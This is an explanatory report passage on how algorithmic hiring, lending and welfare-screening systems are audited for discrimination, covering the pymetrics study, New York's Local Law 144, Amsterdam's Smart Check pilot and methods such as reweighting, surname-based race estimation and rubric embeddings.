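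## How are systems in use audited, and what do audits miss?

An auditor can calculate a fairness measure only if someone supplies the figures it requires. What auditors can prove depends largely on whether they see only a system's outputs or can rerun the model on its own data.

### Four levels of access

An auditor who has only a system's outputs can count whom it selects. If the benefits office published only its flags by birthplace, outsiders could see that it investigates foreign-born claimants far more often, but not which flags were wrong or what causes the gap. Outputs alone can still reveal a severe fault. Rite Aid's face-recognition system produced more than 900 alerts in five days for a single picture on its watch list, according to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, which Chien and colleagues quote. Nearly all of those alerts must have been false, which is clear even without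 knowing the customers' race.

Matched test applications, the method used in the CV studies, can establish what caused a rejection. After the tutoring company iTutor rejected a woman, she applied again with the same details except a later date of birth, and got an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and iTutor settled. In a much larger test, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 big American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of the jobs.

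Such a test covers only the trait the tester varies, and it cannot show whether a program or a person turned the applicant down. It also does not work on every system, because a tester can invent a CV but can hardly fake how a particular person plays a computer game.

Records of real decisions show how a system treats real applicants at the thresholds an organisation actually uses. If the records include outcomes, as ProPublica's data on COMPAS did, auditors can also calculate error rates. But applicants differ in many ways at once, so auditors usually adjust for some of these differences with regression, and the choice of adjustments can decide the result. New York's financial regulator used this method after customers complained that the Apple Card gave women less credit than men. In 2021 it reported no unlawful discrimination, and the bank could explain each disputed decision by ordinary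 lending factors such as credit score, debt and income. But if a lender's model relied on a feature that mostly stood in for sex, an analysis that held this feature constant would find no gap, even if the lender refused many more women than men.

With the model and its data, an auditor can change one input and rescore everybody, as the reporters did in Rotterdam, or train a new model to predict a different label, as the researchers did with the health-cost algorithm. Only this access lets an auditor test whether a different design would work equally well. Outsiders don't always need to hold the personal files, since Amsterdam let them test its welfare-fraud model remotely. Even with this access, an auditor can't tell from the code whether officials follow the scores, and errors in the labels carry over into the auditor's calculations.

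### How pymetrics turned games into recommendations

The pymetrics study is mainly of the third kind, though the researchers also had some access to the models. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 job applications screened by the company pymetrics. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3,372,132 people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

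Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. pymetrics stored the results and reused them whenever the same person applied for another position within 330 days.

To build a model, pymetrics needed the game results of at least 50 people who already worked for the employer in the same role. It trained the model to distinguish their results from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended everyone who scored above 0.5. At the average position, it recommended 58.2 per cent of applicants. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation.

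Applicants' names and race were not among the inputs, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

### Why the overall figures passed

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had also pooled their data and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

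Bommasani and colleagues criticize American guidelines for judging discrimination job by job. They tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The counts below are what remained after correcting for the number of tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications to those positions | Group's applicants who tried at least one |
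|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

If Black and Asian applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced.

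The last two columns are easy to confuse. The researchers' own press summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26 per cent as the share of Black *applicants* who applied to positions with adverse impact, but in the paper that is the share of their *applications*. The share of applicants is higher, 30.7 per cent, because an applicant counts if even one of their applications went to such a position.

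An invented vendor with two clients shows how pooling can hide a gap.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 232 of 400 (58%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.97 |
| Finance | 36 of 100 (36%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 268 of 500 (54%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.89 |

The vendor passes because the large warehouse job, where outcomes are nearly equal across groups, dilutes the disparity in the finance job. The researchers usually explain the effect with a different example, in which a model favours a group for one kind of job and disfavours it for another, so the gaps cancel out. That can happen too, but only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so dilution probably explains more of the result.

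To limit false alarms from so many tests, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It uses each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the m tests from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the p-value in place k with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. The fourth would have been significant in a study of one position, but here its p-value of 0.045 is above its limit of 0.04.

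For Black applicants, the results for 82 of 136 positions remained statistically significant after the correction. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the significant results, so perhaps four of the 82 are still due to chance. The researchers think the uncorrected results could matter just as much to a regulator. That seems right for an investigation of one employer with one job, because it involves only one test.

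### One vendor and many employers

The researchers found 42 of the vendor's models in use at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score twice, but few people did. More commonly, different models scored the same stored game results, often in similar ways.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. As a rough guide, if each position independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, only about 3 per cent of people would be rejected by all four. The observed rate was also significantly higher than the researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation, but this group had only 522 people, so the figure rests on about 20 cases.

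Because pymetrics could rerun its models, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had the company score 939 past applicants with 495 models. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant, but people apply to far fewer than 495 positions. When the simulation restricted people to models that had judged similar applicants, they needed 25 applications for a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

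It is less certain that the shared vendor caused this. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the 83,000 invented applications from the study by Kline and his co-authors, in which employers rejected the same applicant no more often than would be expected if each decided independently. Those CVs were designed to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about any of them. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten human recruiters might well have rejected many of the same people. The pymetrics records do not show how human screeners would have treated these applicants, so they cannot be used to determine whether the software was more or less fair than human screening.

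About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, and the analysis left out positions with too few answers. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm as a result. That is true of the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who withheld their race also played differently. Only 16 per cent of applicants said they lived in the United States and more than half gave no country, so the American standard serves here as a benchmark and may not have been the law that applied.

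The researchers also did not establish why the gaps arose. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the team, Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk with balloons that the player can pop, and people who have experienced poverty may play it more cautiously than people who have not. The employees who served as models for each job may also have been mostly from one group.

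### Auditing without data on race

Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names and did not try to guess their race. Other auditors often have to guess, because the company never asked people their race. The insurer Allstate, for example, kept no record of its policyholders' race, so in a case against it that ended in 2007, it could not notify the people who might be owed something.

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is proportional to

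P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Suppose a woman has a surname shared by people who are 60 per cent Black and 40 per cent white. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, so the probability that she is Black is 1.2/1.6, or 75 per cent. The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

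When an auditor assigns people to a race that each has a 75 per cent probability of belonging to, about one in four assignments is wrong. The effect on the measured gap between groups depends on which people are misclassified. Suppose a lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and approves 50 per cent of the Black applicants and 70 per cent of the white ones. The auditor assigns each applicant to the more likely race and classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly.

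| | Approved, "Black" | Approved, "white" | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |
| Guessed race, errors unrelated to approval | 54% | 66% | 12 points | 0.82 |
| Guessed race, errors related to approval | 46% | 74% | 28 points | 0.62 |

In the second row, the auditor's "Black" group contains 800 Black and 200 white people, each approved at the usual rate for their race. Mixing the groups narrows the measured gap between their approval rates, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

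In the third row, neighbourhood affects both the auditor's guess about race and the lender's decision. The Black applicants whom the auditor does not identify as Black live in mostly white, richer areas, and the lender approves 70 per cent of them, against 45 per cent of other Black applicants. The white applicants whom the auditor mistakes for Black live in poorer areas, and the lender approves 50 per cent of them, against 75 per cent of other white applicants. Because the guesses sort people partly by wealth, they exaggerate the racial gap in approval rates.

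An auditor with only the guesses cannot tell which of these is happening. Giving a low and a high estimate, as the study of American tax audits did, is much better than giving a single figure, but few auditors have the kind of voter records those researchers used to check their estimates. Despite the surname method's errors, Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts relies on a version of it to measure whether the adverts reach different racial groups.

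### New York City's Local Law 144

New York was the first city to require audits of hiring software. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditor must be independent and calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

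The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though at some risk under other laws. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 10 per cent, its audit can show little disparity even when one group is nearly absent from the interviews.

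Another weakness is that employers may rely on an audit of their vendor's data from many clients. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all of it. In the pymetrics study, the pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. An employer with one of the 82 positions could have truthfully published that number, whatever the ratio for its own position. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to take such an audit at face value.

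Many employers publish no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered and do not have to tell anyone their decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law.

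The published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general. Nearly all of those the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, but an employer that gets a bad result has a strong reason to decide that its recruiters never gave the score much weight, and so not to publish the audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years that called enforcement ineffective. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. An IT firm's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the figure as nine of 12 calls and says that the department received two complaints in two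 years. The Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that applicants often do not know that software screened them, which would limit the value of even a perfect hotline.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The briefing advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws. More inspectors can find badly done audits, but they cannot do much about null compliance while employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It is unclear whether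 the city has fined anyone under the law yet.

### What investigators lack

Regulators and claimants can sometimes force a company to hand over its records, which academics can rarely do, but they still struggle to prove their cases. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and public records up to May 2025 and analysed 15 American enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination, including lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators. Many filings never reach a searchable database, so this list is incomplete. Besides ways of handling missing data on race, the researchers identify four things that investigators need and academic work mostly doesn't supply.

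Audits lack a practical way to find a less discriminatory model. Many models can be about equally accurate while producing quite different disparities, and homeowners who sued State Farm in 2022 over its claims-processing software asked whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Existing methods either build a single "fair" model, often losing accuracy, or search through enormous numbers of models with no guarantee of finding the best one.

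Investigators also have to deal with scores that are built from other scores. SafeRent's tenant score drew on credit scores, which other companies had calculated from credit histories that already differed by race. Most research corrects one model at a time, so it offers little help in working out how much each score contributed to a refusal, or whether correcting the first score would also correct the final one.

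Audits also miss the size of the harm. Courts generally want a gap that is statistically significant, large enough to matter and traceable to the disputed practice, and a claimant seeking compensation must also put a monetary figure on the harm. A difference in false positive rates does not establish any of these by itself. For example, the loss from a refused mortgage includes the wealth the family would have built up over the years.

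The most basic problem is missing records. Academic methods usually assume that the auditor has the complete training data, but investigators may get only two years of data out of five, or fragments of code from a model that the company has since replaced. Chien and colleagues want methods for reconstructing old models and for calculating the minimum set of records an audit needs. These would help, but no statistical method can recover files that a company never kept. A legal duty to report data can make outside analysis possible. American lenders must report data on their mortgage applications, so applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite a regulator's analysis of those public figures. Hiring vendors have no comparable duty, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage the next vendor from sharing data voluntarily.

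### When the audit accepts the wrong target

Better records would not help an auditor who never questions what the system predicts. The health-cost algorithm passed a test based on costs. An audit of the kind New York requires would have reported adverse impact against white patients, the wrong group, because the algorithm selected them less often than Black patients, giving them an impact ratio of roughly 0.65.

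Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call the general problem "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, an auditor checks the resulting model against technical standards, and the choice then reaches the public with the auditor's certification. They do not suggest that auditors hide anything. They want every audit to state who set the objective, which alternatives that person considered, and why the recorded quantity is a fair stand-in for the real aim.

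An auditor can report what effect a different prediction target would have without setting policy. A tax authority may prefer to pursue wrongly claimed credits, and an accountant or statistician has no mandate to overrule it. Researchers who studied the tax audits made this kind of comparison when they showed that predicting all unpaid tax would reverse the racial gap. The comparison requires access to the model's data and to records of a second outcome, which an auditor who receives only selection rates does not have.

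The pymetrics models have the same weakness. They predicted whether an applicant played games like the people already in the job, not whether the applicant would do the job well. If pymetrics had equalised its selection rates at every position, it would have passed the researchers' test without showing whether the people it recommended were better at the work than those it turned away. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the first screen and see how they fare. This would give employers evidence about the people their software normally rejects, but they would still have to decide what counts as doing well, and a manager's rating can be as biased as any other label.

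## Does correcting the design remove the disparity?

Replacing the cost label in the health algorithm removed 84 per cent of one measured disparity. This worked because the researchers had found the cause and the patients' records already contained a better label. When Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model, its staff knew about most of the errors described so far and set out to avoid them, but they had neither a known cause to correct nor a better label in their records.

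### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been doing this by hand, and more than half of the investigations they started found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). During an investigation, applicants might wait for money while officials checked their bank statements or visited their homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

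The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city gave journalists the code and several versions of the model.

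Smart Check's main weakness was its training labels. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not, a judgement the city admitted was subjective. More than half of these cases had the "worthy" label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
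|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Among applicants whose papers were in order, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that the city's label marked about 47 per cent of the Dutch cases and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases as worth investigating, a large enough difference for the two measures of error to conflict.

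Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate reflected efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, but if the non-Dutch share had fallen to 13.7 per cent, the city would have called the model fair even though an innocent non-Dutch applicant still had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for an innocent Dutch one. A smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were innocent, so the same share of wrong flags would have fallen on proportionally fewer people.

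The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the city had left out the demographic inputs, by its chosen measure the model still wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30 per cent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

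### How reweighting works

The team then used reweighting, which changes how much each old case counts in training but leaves the features unchanged. Suppose a city has 1,000 old investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one, and staff marked half of all cases as worthy.

| Nationality and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
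| Western, worthy | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not worthy | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

If nationality and label were unrelated, half of the 600 Western cases would be worthy, which makes 300. There are only 240, so each gets a weight of 300/240 = 1.25. In general, for group a and label y,

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

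The training algorithm then multiplies each error by the weight of the case. An error on one of the 140 non-Western "not worthy" cases counts as 1.43 errors instead of one, so avoiding it has more influence on the model. Suppose non-Western applicants more often have several registered addresses. In the original data, a long list of addresses predicts the "worthy" label partly because it is correlated with nationality. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the addresses lose that part of their predictive value. Setting the weights requires data on nationality, but the finished model does not use nationality as an input.

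This is one standard formula. Amsterdam changed all four weights in the same directions as the formula does, raising them for Western "worthy" and non-Western "not worthy" cases and lowering them for the other two.

Reweighting does not account for why the recorded rates differ, and Amsterdam could not tell why they did. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, reweighting undid some of the label bias. But if those applicants really did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, reweighting obscured a real pattern in the training data.

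In testing, the correction made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal. The model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, listed more equal treatment on almost every sensitive characteristic as an advantage over existing practice.

Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and this disparity grew after reweighting. The city missed it because it never tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned about this kind of problem, arguing that balancing errors between nationalities could still leave women with a migration background worse off, or only those in certain postcodes,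 and that such biases would be hard to find.

### The pilot and its reversal

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time its flags had consequences. The disparities were now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

Accounts of the model's general performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted one. The city reported in its project history on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account of performance can be very certain, because the city had no caseworkers' decisions on the same applications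 to compare with the model's. The model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as the end date, presumably because the pilot was over by then. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the autumn of 2024, but that must be a year late, since Lighthouse's own technical account also gives November 2023. By the city's rough estimate, it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

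### Why the bias may have changed direction

The threshold, which would have been easy to raise, probably explains the excess of flags. A model trained on cases that were more than half "worthy" will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants, so too many of them will score above 0.56. But a low threshold does not obviously explain why the errors moved from one group to another. It can change the size of a gap if the groups' scores are spread differently.

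People who applied for welfare in mid-2023 may have had different jobs, debts and households from those in the test data, which came from the pandemic years. The weights, tuned to the old cases, may also have corrected too strongly for the new ones. Overcorrection could explain the reversal by nationality but not, at least directly, the reversal by sex, since the team had not tried to correct the disparity by sex.

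The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, or 40. A rate 22 per cent higher among the 800 women would give 49. If the model's underlying error rate were the same for both sexes, a gap of at least nine people would still occur about a third of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the same ratio would give 160 men and 195 women, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 per cent of the time. At the 5 per cent rate, the city would have needed some 13,500 applications for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of 22 per cent.

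The labels may also have affected the pilot's results. An enforcement officer decided whether each flagged application was worth investigating. If these officers were stricter than the experts in the earlier test, or more lenient with some groups, the model's error rates would have changed even if its scores had not.

Nobody has separated these causes, and the records may not make it possible. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report. The pilot establishes at most that the correction was not dependable. That is a weaker finding than "the model was biased against women", but it was enough to worry an official who had to promise that the system did not discriminate. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, which oversees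 human rights in the Netherlands, reached a similar conclusion about Dutch organisations in general in *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026). It found that fairness measures can form part of a test for discrimination but cannot prove or prevent discrimination by themselves, and it recommends active monitoring.

### Must one gap widen when another narrows?

The impossibility results show that when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot bring all the gaps to zero, but they do not rule out making all of them smaller. Lighthouse Reports goes further than these results when it says, in discussing the trade-offs in Smart Check, that if base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition is mathematically certain to increase it by another.

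Smart Check's figures provide a counterexample. A hypothetical better model makes the same correct flags as the first model but half as many wrong flags in each group.

| Measure | First model: Dutch / non-Dutch | Gap | Better model: Dutch / non-Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% / 53.0% | 18.5 points | 27.7% / 44.2% | 16.5 points |
| False positive rate | 25.9% / 43.9% | 18.0 points | 12.9% / 21.9% | 9.0 points |
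| False discovery rate | 39.6% / 33.3% | 6.3 points | 24.7% / 20.0% | 4.7 points |

Every gap narrows, and the false negative rates stay as they were. The base rates have not changed either.

Halving the number of wrong flags would be hard, and perhaps no model could do it with Amsterdam's data. The investigators' description does fit what the city did. If the first model had simply stopped wrongly flagging 40 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the gap in false positive rates would have shrunk from 18 to 8 percentage points, but the gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6 to nearly 12, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable. A remedy that only shifts errors between groups will often narrow one gap and widen the other like this. Removing errors need not, which is a good reason to look for better features and labels before adjusting a model to fit a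 fairness measure.

### Constraints and separate thresholds

Reweighting acts on the data before training. A designer can also build fairness into the training itself, by having the trainer minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training. Higher values allow more errors in order to narrow the gap. The designer has to choose which gap to reduce and how many additional errors to accept, and the guarantee covers only the training data. A Smart Check model trained with this constraint could still have shown a disparity in a pilot, as the reweighted one did.

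Amsterdam could also have kept the model unchanged and given each group its own threshold, flagging Dutch applicants above 0.56 and non-Dutch applicants above, say, 0.65. This would have taken little work, and the city could have adjusted the thresholds during the pilot as errors appeared. But the city would have had to look up each applicant's nationality and treat two people with the same score differently, which is close to the textbook definition of disparate treatment.

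In a 2023 paper reprinted by Black and Stoyanovich in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, Emily Black, Rakshit Naidu and colleagues are sceptical of forcing a finished system to meet a fairness measure. They say practitioners tend to choose the measure somewhat arbitrarily, and that this approach can leave the underlying fault in place and sometimes makes the disparity worse. They prefer to re-examine the choice of target, the data and the features, form a hypothesis about the cause, change the suspected cause and test again.

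This is good advice but hard to follow. The researchers asked 37 graduate students, all of whom had studied machine learning, to trace harms in an application of their choice back to design decisions. The students struggled, even after a lecture full of examples. The researchers also surveyed the technical literature and found that most work concentrates on the modelling stage, while much less addresses whether to build the system and what it should predict.

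### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Training the same kind of model twice, with slightly different features or settings, can produce two models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A designer can therefore train many models, discard those that are clearly less accurate, and choose the remaining one with the smallest disparity. The legal term for such a model is a "less discriminatory alternative", and it is up to the courts to decide whether a company must look for one.

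In a rare public example, the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model, which used information about applicants' education. The firm found a legally relevant difference between the approval rates of Black and white applicants. It ruled out using separate models for each group or using race as an input, because both might break lending law. Instead, it trained models on different combinations of features and measured the disparity each produced.

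The search for a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model found one, though it predicted somewhat less well. Relman Colfax argued that the loss was small enough for the two models to count as equivalent, but no rule sets how large a loss is acceptable. By the time the search ended, Upstart had already replaced the model under investigation. Black, Naidu and colleagues think that looking beyond features, for instance at the target or the training sample, might have produced a better model sooner.

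If developers run a search of this kind on 200 models that all have the same underlying gap between two groups, some models will show a smaller gap on the test data by luck, and the developers will pick one of those. The gap will then grow again with new applicants. Smart Check shows that fairness on test data may not carry over to new applicants, although the city corrected one model and did not search through hundreds. Developers need to test the chosen model on data they didn't use to choose it, but a company with only a few hundred minority applicants may not have enough records for both steps.

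### A rubric for biased labels

Searching among equally accurate models does not help if the label is biased, because models are then rated as accurate for reproducing the bias. The best solution is a better label, but many organisations have only past human judgements to use as labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried to get around this by changing the features instead of the label.

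Researchers used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then corrupted them by adding b points on average to each man's score and subtracting b points from each woman's. They trained models on the corrupted scores and checked whom the models would admit.

The usual way to feed essays and references into a model is to convert the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures its content. Sex was not among the inputs, but the embeddings gave it away almost perfectly. Given one man's application and one woman's, a second model could tell which was which 99.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. Their theory predicts that the male version will score higher by

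−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

points. The 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changes the model's impression of the applicant's sex. With b = 1, the same application gains about 1.2 points by appearing to come from a man. With b = 2.5, the top fifth of applicants contained almost no women. (The −0.67 is a small penalty for men that appears even with uncorrupted scores, probably because the embeddings miss some relevant information that is correlated with sex.)

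Removing names, pronouns and other gendered words had a limited effect, since the second model could still tell men from women 81 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of the male and female versions necessarily removed the difference between them, but it also cancelled the −0.67, and women lost places for no good reason.

The rubric method starts with the criteria that ought to matter. The researchers and the admissions staff drew up 396 of them, such as the grade in a microeconomics course, years of work in a given sector and the strength of a reference. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series marked every application on each criterion, and the prediction model received only those marks. Its predictions showed practically no preference for either version of an application. At every level of bias the researchers tried, this method admitted the most women and the applicants with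 the best original scores.

Some of this success comes from the design of the experiment. The same admissions office supplied both the "true" scores and the criteria, so the criteria were bound to predict those scores well. The added bias also depended on sex alone, while real prejudice may attach to particular things that women do. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and biased officers mark women down, the model will learn to give public service little weight, and no rubric will prevent this. The method also takes a lot of expert time, and it rules out using race or sex even where that would help people, as in diabetes screening. It still looks like the most promising recent idea for CVs and other free text, but it needs to be tested on labels that contain real bias rather than bias added for an experiment.

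### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The argument for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is that adding a fairness requirement to the most accurate model possible can only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the requirement rules out some models and adds none. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the extra violent crime that would result from such a trade-off in Broward County. Google and the American defence research agency DARPA have also described trade-offs of this kind.

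In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Oxford law professor Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One of his arguments is that many definitions of fairness are about accuracy, since they compare error rates between groups. This is the weakest part of his case, because a model can equalise error rates by becoming less accurate for the group it used to be more accurate for, which improves fairness by reducing accuracy.

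His argument from model multiplicity is better. He quotes work by Black and others which holds that several equally accurate models almost always exist, and that with some effort a designer can almost certainly find one that discriminates less than the current model. If so, the simple argument is correct but often unimportant, because the requirement may reduce accuracy by close to zero. Some evidence from practice supports this. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) adjusted thresholds by group in projects on education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, so that people in need were equally likely to be picked for help whichever group they belonged to, and found that the loss of accuracy was negligible.

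Cofone's main point is that people measure accuracy against a label that may be wrong, as when arrests are used as a measure of crime. In the rubric experiment, the rubric model was worse than the other models at predicting the corrupted scores but better at predicting the original ones. A manager who looked only at the usual accuracy figure, measured against the corrupted scores, would have rejected the fairest model and concluded that fairness came at the expense of accuracy.

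The two sides of the debate over whether fairness reduces accuracy are mostly answering different questions. A strict fairness requirement can reduce accuracy when the label is trustworthy and the model is already as good as the data allow. If the label is biased, or nobody has tried hard to improve the model, the requirement may leave accuracy unchanged or even increase it. Few organisations can show that they are in the first situation, and one that refuses to change its model on accuracy grounds should be asked for evidence. Even when the label is biased, not every correction is an improvement, because someone still has to find out which way the label is wrong, which Amsterdam never did.

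### Models and the people they replace

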